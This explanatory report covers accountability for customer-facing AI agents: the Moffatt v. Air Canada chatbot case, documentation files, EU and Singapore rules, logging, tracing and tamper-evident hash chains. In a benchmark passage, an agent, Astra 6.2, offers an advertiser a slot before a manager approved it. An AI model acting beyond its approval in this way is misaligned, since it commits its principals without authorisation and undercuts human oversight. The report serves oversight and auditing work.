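# Accountability for Customer-Facing AI Agents: Documentation, Human Oversight and Responsibility for Errors

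## What it means to hold a company to account for its AI agent

An AI agent is a software system built on a language model that converses with people and uses tools to act, for example by issuing a refund or changing an account. Companies now use such agents to answer customers and apply company policy. The deployer is the company that uses the agent to serve its customers, and the provider is the company that supplies the model or the finished agent product. Accountability for the agent is a duty to explain and justify its conduct to someone who can question that conduct, judge it and impose consequences. Meeting this duty requires documents, records, human checks, a way to correct errors and clarity about who owes what to whom.

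### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A small dispute over two air tickets, described in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), shows what happens when most of that is missing. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly replied that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply linked to the policy on the same website, under which the airline did not consider requests made after the journey.

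Moffatt paid C$794.98 for the outward flight and, five days later, C$845.38 for the return. An employee had said by telephone that the bereavement fare would be about C$380 each way. Moffatt applied for the difference on 17 November, and emails between the two sides continued into February 2023. On 5 February Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. Three days later an employee admitted that the chatbot had given "misleading words" and pointed out the link. The employee said that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but the airline did not pay the difference.

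The Civil Resolution Tribunal is a public body in British Columbia that hears small claims of up to $5,000, according to the law firm Lerners. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements. The company must have owed the customer a duty of care, made an untrue or misleading statement, and been negligent in making it. The customer must have reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Rivers found all five. The duty of care arose from the ordinary relationship between a business and its customer, and Moffatt's persistence in seeking the refund was consistent with their claim that they would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

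Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for the whole website. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the other page. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why that page deserved more trust than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

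Much of the case turned on what the airline did not produce. It gave the tribunal no information about what kind of system the chatbot was. It relied on terms in its tariff, the contract that governs its fares, without supplying them, so Rivers held that it had not proven a contractual defence. And it denied "each and every" allegation while offering no evidence of the true bereavement fare, which it was better placed than anyone to know. On this last point Rivers drew an adverse inference: when a party fails to provide relevant evidence and does not adequately explain why, an adjudicator may assume that the evidence would not have helped it. He accepted Moffatt's figure of $380. With taxes and charges added, he put the overpayment at $650.88, and interest and fees brought the order to $812.02. (The two tickets add up to $1,640.36, while the decision has $1,630.36, so the award appears to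 be $10 too low.)

The tribunal gave little reason for finding Air Canada negligent, which the technology lawyer Sookman (2024) regrets in the commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. Sookman suggests that the airline might have defended itself by showing how it had trained and tested the chatbot. The tribunal could then have found the reply inaccurate but not negligent. The system was not a language model, though some reports called it an AI chatbot. According to National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, an Air Canada spokesperson said that the airline had developed it before generative AI became available, and the tribunal heard no evidence on the question. Lawyers can therefore learn little about language models from the case. It is more useful as an example of a company that had to answer for an automated reply and brought almost no evidence in its defence.

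### Bovens's definition

Whether anyone held Air Canada to account depends on what the phrase means, and people use it loosely. The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), compared the concept to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrow definition. He was writing about European Union institutions, but his definition fits companies with little change.

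For Bovens, accountability is a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor first informs the forum of what it did, then the two debate whether the information is adequate and the conduct legitimate, and then the forum judges. Bovens argues that consequences must be possible, even if nobody is actually punished, because an actor with nothing to fear from the forum's judgement is only volunteering information. Some scholars disagree and consider reporting and debate enough. He writes of "consequences" rather than "sanctions" because some effective forums, such as ombudsmen, get people their money back even though they often have no formal power to sanction.

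| Element of Bovens's definition | In Moffatt v. Air Canada |
|---|---|
| Actor | Air Canada; the tribunal refused to put the chatbot in its place |
| Forum | Moffatt, by email; then the tribunal |
| Obligation | The airline's duty of care to a customer, and the tribunal's instruction to parties to provide all relevant evidence |
| Explanation and justification | An employee admitted "misleading words"; the airline gave no account of how the chatbot came to produce them |
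| Questions | Moffatt confronted the airline with the screenshot; the tribunal examined written submissions and evidence |
| Judgement | The airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate |
| Consequences | $812.02 within 14 days, enforceable through the Provincial Court |

The actor is the company, not the AI agent. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies nearly the same test to AI itself and concludes that too much of today's AI fails it, because people cannot question it or discuss its actions with it, let alone sanction it. A customer-facing agent built on a language model easily passes part of this test, since anyone can ask it why it refused a refund and get a fluent reason. But the reason may have little to do with what happened, and the agent has no money to repay and no job to lose. Treating the company as the actor gives the forum someone it can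 sanction. The forum also does not have to find the individual at fault. Bovens observes that courts often turn directly to the organisation and hold it to account for the collective outcome. How the company then divides the blame among the many people involved is a separate matter.

Two parties acted as the forum in this case. Moffatt could question the airline and judge its answers but could not impose consequences, which came from the tribunal. Bovens allows the consequences to come from a different body than the one that asks the questions. A customer who has never heard of such a tribunal, or who does not think $650 is worth the trouble, can only write to the company.

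Air Canada faced a judgement and an order to pay, but the case lacks an explanation. The decision does not show who wrote the chatbot's reply, how long it had been on the website or how many other bereaved customers had read it. Blame and sanctions are only part of the purpose of accountability. *Designing for Accountable Agents*, a 2026 paper on what accountability would require of autonomous software, puts more weight on learning and better conduct in future, though it concedes that the concept remains unsettled. On that view, the most valuable moment in the dispute was probably when an employee said the airline would update the chatbot, but nobody outside the company could check that it did.

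### Transparency, moral responsibility and liability

Several neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with accountability, and a company can satisfy any of them while leaving its customers without an answer.

Transparency means that people can see what a company does. Air Canada's correct policy was on a public page, one click from the wrong advice, but this did not help Moffatt. Open information helps a forum ask better questions, but as Bovens points out, it does not by itself involve scrutiny by any particular forum. A retailer could publish its refund agent's error rate every month and still have nobody assigned to reply to customers affected by the errors.

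Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) start from a standard philosophical account on which a person is to blame for a harm if their faulty action caused it. They connect this to Bovens's scheme by treating those at fault as natural candidates for the actor and saying that those harmed deserve a place in the forum. But a forum may call on a company's director because of the director's position, or on a company because it can pay, even when somebody else made the mistake. Cooper and colleagues also revisit co-author Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 warning that people would shift blame onto computers as if they were moral actors. Air Canada's argument about its chatbot is nearly a textbook example of this.

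Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that writers often conflate responsibility with liability, and that focusing on who must pay distracts from other useful questions. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024), a survey of the field, treats liability as a part of accountability, which seems right because payment is one of the consequences an actor may face. Liability and the other parts of accountability can still occur separately. Moffatt received compensation but no explanation, while a customer who takes a complaint to an ombudsman may get a full explanation from a company that no one can order to pay.

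Bovens also distinguishes accountability from control, which matters for much of what companies call oversight. Control covers every means of directing conduct, including orders given in advance, while accountability concerns conduct that has already happened. A rule that an employee must approve any refund above a certain sum is a form of control. It becomes part of accountability when someone can later ask the employee or the company why the refund went through. The two are linked in practice because people and companies that expect hard questions tend to adjust what they do beforehand.

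### What an agent adds to a chatbot

Air Canada's chatbot only gave information. Moffatt had to book the flights and apply for the refund, and employees decided on the application, so people had to act between the chatbot's error and any payment. An agent can read a complaint, decide on it, and issue or refuse a refund in a single conversation, before any employee knows that the case exists.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) distinguish between agents whose work a person checks before it takes effect and agents that act without that check. A programmer reviews what a coding assistant writes, but nobody reviews what an automated customer-service system does before it affects the customer. An agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may therefore be a good assistant but an unacceptable replacement for a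 person. They tested 15 models on 26 tasks at a simulated airline service desk. Of the rule breaches they looked for, wrong charges and refunds were the most common in every model. The newest models broke the rules much less often, and serious breaches were rare.

Mistakes are also harder to take back when an agent acts. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala et al., 2026) tested agents in a simulated office workday. Astra 6.2, the best-performing model, was scheduling television programmes in one task when it offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved it. The agent later wrote that there was no confirmed date, but by then the advertiser was treating the slot as available.

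An agent also takes many steps, whereas a simple chatbot looks up a reply. To settle a refund, an agent may have to identify the customer, find the order, retrieve the policy, judge whether the goods qualify, work out the sum and issue the payment. If errors at these six steps are independent and any one of them spoils the result, the agent must get each step right about 99.83% of the time to be right in 99% of cases (0.9983⁶ ≈ 0.99). An auditor cannot tell from a wrong refund alone which step failed. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents repeating a task tend to choose similar kinds of action but in a different order, which makes the auditor's work harder still.

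The same request can also get different answers on different days. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times and scored each agent's consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds four times in five scores only 0.36. Scores were generally low, and overall reliability had improved only slightly over two years of more capable models. In *CoworkerBench*, the best agent completed 84.0% of tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 50.0% in all three. The benchmark was deliberately limited to tasks that at least one of four strong models had failed, so these figures don't carry over to routine refunds. The gap between them still suggests that one good demonstration is not enough to judge an agent.

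Refund decisions can also vary because the policy itself is ambiguous. Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026), in *DRIP-R*, built 400 return requests around ambiguous clauses in Amazon's return policy, such as the condition that goods be "unused". Four models all gave the same outcome in only 4.2% of these cases. When the researchers ran each model three times on a sample, pairs of runs agreed 28.6% of the time for the least consistent model and 69.5% for the most consistent. The researchers chose only cases with more than one defensible answer, and people asked to judge some of them disagreed about as much as the models did, so the results do not show that human staff would have been more consistent. But a retailer that refunds one customer and refuses another on the same facts has to justify both decisions, and it cannot find out what happened in the first conversation by running the agent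 again.

Finally, an AI agent can repeat the same error with every customer it applies to. An agent that works from the wrong version of a returns policy will mislead everyone who asks about it until somebody notices, whereas an employee who misremembers the return period misleads only the customers they serve. Repeated errors need different remedies from isolated ones, and a single complaint seldom shows which kind it is.

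### A retailer's refund agent

Suppose a retailer lets an agent handle refund requests. Such agents are an ordinary product, and Amazon's cloud business now offers them to customer-service departments, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026). In this invented example, the agent handles 2,000 conversations a day and gets 1% of them wrong. The retailer spends $6 each time a person takes over a conversation, and each wrong decision that stands costs it $60.

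The agent therefore makes 20 wrong decisions a day, which cost $1,200 if nobody corrects them. Having a person take over every conversation would cost $12,000. A retailer that looked only at these two sums would accept the errors, and for many of the 2,000 conversations that is probably the right choice. But each of the 20 customers may ask for an explanation, and the retailer can't give one by pointing to the 1,980 correct decisions. Errors can also cluster, which the averages don't show. If all 20 have one cause, such as an outdated return period, and the retailer takes a week to notice, it has 140 customers to find and a bill of $8,400.

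Suppose the agent refuses one of the 20 a refund for a pair of boots she returned on time, and she writes to complain. Whoever replies needs documents, written before the agent went live, that set out what it was allowed to decide and under which policy. They also need the log, which is the stored record of what the agent received, retrieved, said and did, and of what people approved. From the log they can get a trace, which links the entries for her case in order, to find the step that went wrong. Human review, in which a person checks the agent's proposed or completed work, might have caught the refusal before she wrote. Escalation, the transfer of a live case to a person with authority to decide it, might have prevented the agent from making the decision. Once the retailer accepts that the refusal was wrong, it has to correct the decision, look for other customers with the same problem,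 and give her redress, which may be an explanation, a reversal, a payment or an apology.

If the retailer will not pay the customer, the law determines whether she can force it to, and the division of responsibility among provider, deployer and staff determines who bears the cost. All of these arrangements have to keep up with a product that changes every week, so the version of the agent that refused her may no longer be running when her letter arrives.

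## Documents written before the agent goes live

Before the launch, the retailer's own staff need to write a file on what the agent is for, what it can do and who is responsible for it. Whoever replies to the customer about her boots needs this file. The tribunal would have learned from a few such pages what kind of system Air Canada's chatbot was.

### What the file contains

The file can be short. An entry is worth writing if someone will later have a question that depends on it. For the invented refund agent, the file might look like this:

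| Entry | Specimen | Later question |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and excluded uses | Answers questions about orders; grants or refuses refunds on goods bought online. Does not handle injury complaints or decide who may buy on credit | Was this the agent's decision to make? |
| Policy sources | Returns policy, version 14, in force since 1 October: 30 days from delivery. The head of returns approves every new version | Which rule did the agent apply, and was it the right one? |
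| Tools and spending limits | Reads orders; pays refunds of up to $200 per order and $60,000 a day in total. Cannot change addresses or bank details | How much could it have paid out? |
| Versions | Model release of 3 November; prompt 41 | Which version refused her? |
| Test results | 1,000 past cases, 10 wrong | Did the retailer know how often the agent was wrong? |
| Known failures | Miscounts the return period when one order arrives in several parcels | Had anyone seen this error before? |
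| Risk assessment | Wrong refunds: small sums, seldom recoverable. Wrong refusals: reversible, but only if someone notices | Why did the retailer let the agent decide alone? |
| Owner | Ruth Keller, head of returns | Who has to explain the decision? |
| Shutdown | The duty manager withdraws the refund tool, and refund requests go to staff. Last rehearsal: 20 November | Could the retailer have stopped it sooner? |

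The policy entry has to cover every rule the agent states to customers. A company that keeps a rule in two places can end up with contradictory versions, as Air Canada did. If the retailer's returns team cuts the return period from 60 days to 30, they can see from the file that the agent needs the new figure too.

A spending limit is of little use unless the file also records how the retailer enforces it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends enforcing human approval through the system itself where possible, because an instruction in the prompt may be bypassed or "forgotten". The same reasoning applies to spending limits. A payment system that rejects refunds above $200 will do so whatever the customer types, but an agent that is only told the limit in its prompt might still approve a larger one.

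Test results should include the number of cases as well as the error rate. Ten errors in 1,000 cases is a rate of 1%, but even if the cases resemble real traffic, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.5% and 1.8% (a 95% confidence interval). At 2,000 conversations a day, the agent would make between 10 and 37 wrong decisions daily. An overall rate can also hide the fact that some types of request were tested only a few times. Suppose only 20 of the 1,000 cases were returned gifts and the agent got all of them right. Its true error rate on gifts could still be 14%, since an agent with that rate would pass all 20 about one time in twenty (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). An agent can decide the same request differently on different days, so the retailer should run each case several times.

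IMDA's risk assessment separates the severity of a failure from its likelihood. A failure is worse if the agent can change records as well as read them, or if nobody can undo what it did. It is more likely if the agent has more freedom, more steps to complete or more contact with untrusted outside data. In one of the framework's case studies, Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, used similar factors to set an agent's permissions for handling internal IT requests. It first scored each type of request on the severity of a mistake, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles password resets and similar requests, 60% of the total, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample afterwards. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem but an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining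 10%, which include security changes.

Refunds fit this scheme less well. An employee whose password reset fails will certainly complain, but a customer who is wrongly refused a refund may give up. The retailer could easily reverse the refusal but may never learn that it should. The assessment therefore has to count uncontested refusals as a harm, although they never appear in complaint figures.

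The shutdown procedure must include a plan for serving customers while the agent is off. Sending all 2,000 conversations to staff would cost $12,000 a day, and a retailer that has cut its service team may have nobody to take them. Disabling only the refund tool is cheaper, since the agent can still answer questions about deliveries.

### From datasheets to system cards

Researchers have been proposing standard forms for such documents since 2018. That year, Timnit Gebru and colleagues suggested that every dataset come with a datasheet that records how people collected the data and what it is suitable for, like the datasheets for electronic components. Later that year, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that lists a trained model's intended uses and its test results for different groups of people. System cards extended the idea from the model to the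 product around it, including its filters and usage rules. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023, and other large AI companies have since adopted the practice.

A model card belongs in the file, but it describes only one component of a refund agent, and much of what matters about the agent lies outside the model. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space (what it can do) from its autonomy (how freely it can decide how to do it). The action-space depends mainly on the agent's tools and permissions, and autonomy depends mainly on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. The retailer could connect the same model to a tool that only looks up orders or to one that pays out $200 at a time, and the model card would not change. The model's developer also cannot test for errors that come from the retailer's policy, such as an outdated return period.

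### What developers disclose

Some of the entries depend on information that only the provider has, and providers publish little of it. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched public documents for 45 facts about each of 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Eight of those facts concerned safety, and for these the researchers found nothing in 135 of 240 cases (56%).

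| Finding | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Has a system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| No published results of internal safety tests | 25 |
| No information on testing by third parties | 23 |
| No documented default of telling people that they are dealing with an AI | 21 |
| No documented guardrails against harmful actions | 9 |
| No documented way to stop the agent | 4 |

The four agents with their own system cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Business platforms, the Index's closest category to a retailer's refund agent, had the most gaps, with 69 of their 104 safety entries empty, compared with 42 of 96 for chat products. These platforms more often publish certificates for data security and compliance. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, has several such certificates and has undergone penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into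 a system, but the company gives neither the method nor the results. A retailer can learn from this that HubSpot takes some care with data, but not how often the agent gets a decision wrong.

Providers are probably more open with their own customers than these counts indicate, because the Index covers only public information and a provider may share test results under contract. The Index also leaves out agents built for a single field, so a product that only handled refunds would not qualify. The researchers asked every company to correct its entries, but only four made substantive comments.

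Even a cooperative provider could not write the whole file. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent built on a business platform as a joint product, in which neither the platform nor the business can fully see what the other contributed. Research on AI governance has mostly examined the companies that develop models, and Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* that it has neglected deployers, who choose an agent's uses, autonomy and safeguards. Those choices make up most of the refund agent's file. The retailer should document them itself and ask the provider for the rest, especially test results, known failures and notice of any change to the model.

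### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) sets duties according to how risky a system's use is. Most customer-service agents fall outside its high-risk categories, so the Act does not require a documentation file for them. Their providers' main duty is disclosure. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design chatbots and agents so that people know they are dealing with an AI. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the notice must come at the start of the first interaction. Providers may omit it only where a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI, and the Commission reads this exception narrowly. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Providers must also mark AI-generated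 text in a form that machines can detect, with some exceptions.

The Act's definition of a provider includes any company that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name. A retailer that commissions an agent and puts its own brand on it may therefore have to make the disclosure itself. This matters because business platforms generally leave it to their business customers to tell people about the AI, as Staufer and colleagues found.

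The Act imposes its heaviest duties on certain categories of AI system, which it calls high-risk. Those most relevant to customer service judge whether a person is creditworthy, assess risk or set prices for life and health insurance, or decide who is eligible for essential public benefits. The law firm McCann FitzGerald points out in *Essential Services Spotlight* that only the uses on the Act's list count, so a service can be essential without making the AI behind it high-risk. The common summary of these categories, "access to essential services", is therefore too broad.

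Some of a company's customer service agents may be high-risk while others are not. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a bank's agent is high-risk if it scores loan applicants but not if it only helps them fill in the form. It can also handle complaints about refused loans without being high-risk, as long as it does not reassess the applicant's creditworthiness. The guidelines classify a health insurance agent that sets premiums as high-risk, but not one that checks whether a claim is valid.

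The retailer's refund agent is clearly outside the high-risk class. It would probably enter the class if the retailer also let it judge which customers could afford to pay in instalments, since the European Commission counts offering credit as an essential service. Having an employee approve each decision would not by itself change that, because the class depends on the system's intended purpose. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the AI does a narrow or preparatory part of the work. Dividing the job among several agents would not change the class either, because the Commission treats linked agents with a common high-risk purpose as one system.

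The intended purpose is whatever the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, so the first entry in the file can have legal consequences. In the European Commission's view, a provider cannot rely on terms of service that rule out credit decisions if its advertising encourages them. A deployer that changes the purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then hand over technical documentation and disclose known failures, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system. A deployer that may add credit decisions later should check for this restriction before buying.

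Providers of high-risk systems must write full technical documentation before launch and keep it for ten years. They also have separate duties on logs and human oversight. An annex to the Act lists the documentation's minimum contents, including the system's intended purpose, versions, design and limitations, its risk management, datasheets on the training data, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The refund agent's file contains much of the same information in far less detail. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

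These heavier duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, mainly because the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their authorities. The law firm Cooley compares the old and new dates:

| Duty | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
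| Machine-readable marking, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A stand-alone high-risk system in use on 2 December 2027 stays exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities are the exception and must comply by August 2030. A lender that changes its credit agent every week may lose the exemption quickly. Without a dated description of the design, the lender will struggle to show an authority that the agent still qualifies.

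### Singapore, NIST and ISO

Companies that want more guidance than the Act gives for ordinary agents can choose among several voluntary frameworks. Of the three below, only Singapore's was written specifically for agents. IMDA published it in January 2026 and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in January 2023, applies to all kinds of AI. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI as a whole.

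| Framework | What it asks of a company | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Disclosure for most customer-service agents; full documentation for high-risk systems | Yes, with fines |
| Singapore's framework | Limit the agent's powers in advance, make people accountable, test and monitor the agent, and inform its users | No |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Govern, map, measure and manage the risks | No |
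| ISO/IEC 42001 | Run a management system for AI, which outside auditors can certify | No, unless a contract requires it |

Singapore's framework is the most useful of the three for writing the refund agent's file because it deals directly with tools, permissions and reversibility. The NIST framework is better for checking that the company has thought about risk systematically, but its users must work out how it applies to a refund tool. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence that a company has procedures for its AI and follows them, but a certified company's agent can still apply the wrong returns policy.

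These frameworks are voluntary, but a company that ignores them can still face legal liability. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* makes this point about Singapore, where organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Following a recognised framework might also help a company defend itself against a negligence claim, because it would have the kind of testing evidence that Air Canada never produced.

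### Whether anyone reads the file

Companies may write these files to satisfy an auditor and then forget them. Many platforms in the AI Agent Index publish compliance certificates but no safety test results, which suggests that some companies document whatever their buyers ask to see. A file can also do harm if managers treat its existence as proof that somebody has checked the agent.

Staff probably read a file only if they need it for something. A release gate, a test or approval that a change must pass before it reaches customers, can create that need. If the owner has to sign off each new version against the test results in the file, at least one person must look at them. Keeping the file current then becomes part of the release and takes extra time.

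Investigators also need documents written before launch. Under the amended AI Act, bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain a system's documentation through the market surveillance authorities, which supervise AI products. If a system falls within a use listed in the Act but its provider considers it too harmless to count as high-risk, the provider must write down its reasons before launch. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 confirms that the authorities can ask to see those reasons.

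No such authority is likely to ask for the refund agent's file. It will be read by complaints staff and occasionally by a tribunal, which may draw an adverse inference if the company produces nothing. The sums in such cases are small, so the better argument for the file is the money it saves the retailer in its own investigations. If an outdated return period causes all of the agent's errors, finding it in a day instead of a week saves the retailer $7,200, enough to pay for many hours of documentation work. This assumes that the policy entry leads staff to the cause, and nobody has shown how often that happens.

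The file can also be used against the company. If the retailer records that its agent miscounts the return period for split deliveries and then leaves the fault in place, a customer's lawyer can show that the retailer knew about it. Some companies will therefore keep the list of known failures vague, but a vague list is of little use to the staff who have to fix the errors and does not help the company show that it took reasonable care. It is safer to put a date and a decision beside each failure, for example that the agent must pass all split deliveries to a person until the fault is fixed.

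A retailer can easily test its file by giving it to an employee who had no part in writing it, along with an old complaint, and asking which policy applied, which version of the agent was running and who could have stopped it. If the employee can't answer a question, the entry that covers it needs more work.

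## Logs, and tracing an error to its cause

The file shows which rule the refund agent should have applied when the customer asked for her money back. To answer her letter, the retailer also needs the log to find out what the agent did.

### What to record

An investigator should be able to reconstruct the case from the log alone. For a refund, the retailer needs to store:

- the customer's messages in full, with any attachments such as photographs
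- every text the agent retrieved, and the version of the policy it came from
- the model release, the prompt version and the tools available to the agent at the time
- each tool call, with its parameters, its result and any error message
- the reply as the customer saw it, which may differ from the model's draft if a filter edited it
- each approval, rejection or override by an employee, and what the employee had on screen
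- who or what acted at each step, how the retailer confirmed the customer's identity, and the time

The inputs are easy to leave out of the logs because a transcript of the agent's replies looks complete without them. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this omission in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and used AI methods to search for the step at which each failure became inevitable. The best method that used only saved records found the exact step in 30% of cases. When the researchers removed the inputs and the description of the system's set-up, it found the step in only 17%. Their way of collecting the data is easy to copy because a layer of software between the agent and the model stores every request and response, so the agent itself doesn't need to change.

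### The trace of one refusal

Each entry in a trace, called a span, covers one piece of work and records its parent, the span that started it. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, provides a common format.

Suppose the customer had ordered socks and boots together. The socks arrived on 24 October and the boots on 5 November. The retailer got the boots back on 27 November, well within the 30 days, and she asked for her money on 30 November. The trace might look like this:

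| Span | Parent | Time | Step | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 10:14:02 | Conversation opens | Customer 7731, logged in to her account; model release of 3 November; prompt 41 |
| 2 | 1 | 10:14:03 | Customer's message | Asks for $140 back for boots, order 58213 |
| 3 | 1 | 10:14:05 | Order lookup | Parameter: order 58213. Result: socks arrived 24 October; boots arrived 5 November and came back 27 November |
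| 4 | 1 | 10:14:06 | Policy search | Query: "return period". Result: version 14, "30 days from delivery" |
| 5 | 1 | 10:14:08 | Model chooses an action | Check the return period, counting from 24 October |
| 6 | 5 | 10:14:09 | Return-period check | Parameters: arrived 24 October, came back 27 November, 30 days. Result: too late, deadline 23 November |
| 7 | 1 | 10:14:11 | Reply | Refuses the refund because the return period ended on 23 November |
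| 8 | 1 | 10:14:11 | Approval | None required for refusals |

The model makes the mistake at span 5, where it counts from the day the socks arrived. The refusal first appears at span 6, but the tool there works correctly with the wrong date. If the log contained only the tool names and the words "too late", an investigator would probably blame the return-period check or conclude that the refusal was right.

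Language models also mistake later symptoms for the cause when they diagnose failures from incomplete records. Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, built 216 faulty runs in which one component picked the wrong record and the effects appeared several steps later. From the full traces, four of the five models they tested found the origin in 85% to 97% of cases, and the fifth found it in 34%. The researchers then removed the agents' decisions and most other content, leaving roughly what a general monitoring tool would keep. The models still noticed almost every failure but located its origin at most 0.5% of the time. About 98% of their answers named a later symptom.

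The researchers designed these artificial faults in pairs that differed only in the decision, so a score near zero was to be expected once the decisions were removed. Their test on 218 natural failures from Chen and colleagues is better evidence. The models found the decisive step in 10% to 24% of these cases with the full content and in none without it.

### What *Auditable Agents* requires

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, argue that nobody can hold a company to account for an agent whose actions they cannot reconstruct. They set five requirements, and an audit fails if any one of them is missing:

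| Requirement | What an auditor must be able to tell | How the refund log could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened | It contains the order lookup but not its result |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context | It omits a first attempt that a spending limit blocked |
| Policy checkability | Whether the agent followed the rules | It has no field for approvals |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible | It names the payment tool but not the agent or employee behind the payment |
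| Evidence integrity | Whether the record is trustworthy | Any engineer can edit it |

Policy checkability is the least obvious of these. Checking the log against a rule may show that the agent complied, that it broke the rule, or that the log has too little information to tell. If an employee must approve refunds above $150 and the log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from the log whether any of those refunds followed the rule, however much else the retailer stores. Before launch, the retailer should therefore check that the log has the fields needed to test each rule.

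The paper also compares existing tools with these requirements. Observability tools, which engineers use to monitor running software, record prompts and tool calls but do not trace responsibility or protect the record against changes. They seldom show retries, fallbacks, approvals and handoffs between agents as separate steps. Only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues compared made tampering detectable. Their assessment of observability tools relies mainly on a 2024 survey of 17 products, so some vendors may have closed these gaps since then.

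Speed is a poor reason to leave these gaps open. The researchers tested their own tool, which intercepts each tool call, checks it against company policy and writes a signed record. It added 8.3 milliseconds to a typical call and more than 23 milliseconds to only one call in a hundred, while a language model takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. However, all of the paper's evidence comes from the researchers' own tools, and they have not yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed agent.

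They also propose an Auditability Card, a form with one question for each of the five requirements and a sixth about what happens when logs are missing. Before buying, a retailer could ask a provider to fill it in.

### Protecting the log against changes

A retailer whose log shows a mistake has a reason to edit it, so a customer or tribunal may want proof that nobody did. A hash chain can provide some. A hash function, written H, turns any text into a short string of fixed length. Anyone can calculate the hash of a text, but a good function makes it impractical to find a second text with the same hash. The log stores a hash with each entry, calculated from the entry and the hash before it:

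h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Suppose someone alters span 3 so that the boots also appear to have arrived on 24 October. The hash of span 3 no longer matches, and neither does any later hash, because each depends on the one before it. An auditor who recalculates the chain finds the first mismatch at span 3.

Someone who controls the whole log can get around a hash chain by recalculating every hash from the altered entry onward. The auditor therefore needs a copy of a hash, kept where the retailer cannot edit it. The retailer can send the last hash of each day to an outside auditor or a timestamping service, which costs almost nothing and makes later changes to any entry up to that point detectable. Nian and colleagues rank digital signatures above hash chains because outsiders can use them to check who signed an entry. But a retailer that holds the signing key can also sign a rewritten log,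 so it still needs the outside copy.

With that copy, the chain proves that nobody has changed, removed or reordered the entries since the retailer sent the hash. Entries can still be false or missing. If the courier reported the wrong delivery date, the chain preserves that date, and it cannot reveal an event that the software never logged. Other parties' records can help fill these gaps. The bank's list of payments, for example, exposes any refund that has no entry in the log. A wrongful refusal leaves no payment to compare, so the customer's copy of the conversation may be the only outside record, as Moffatt's screenshot was.

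### Finding the step that caused the error

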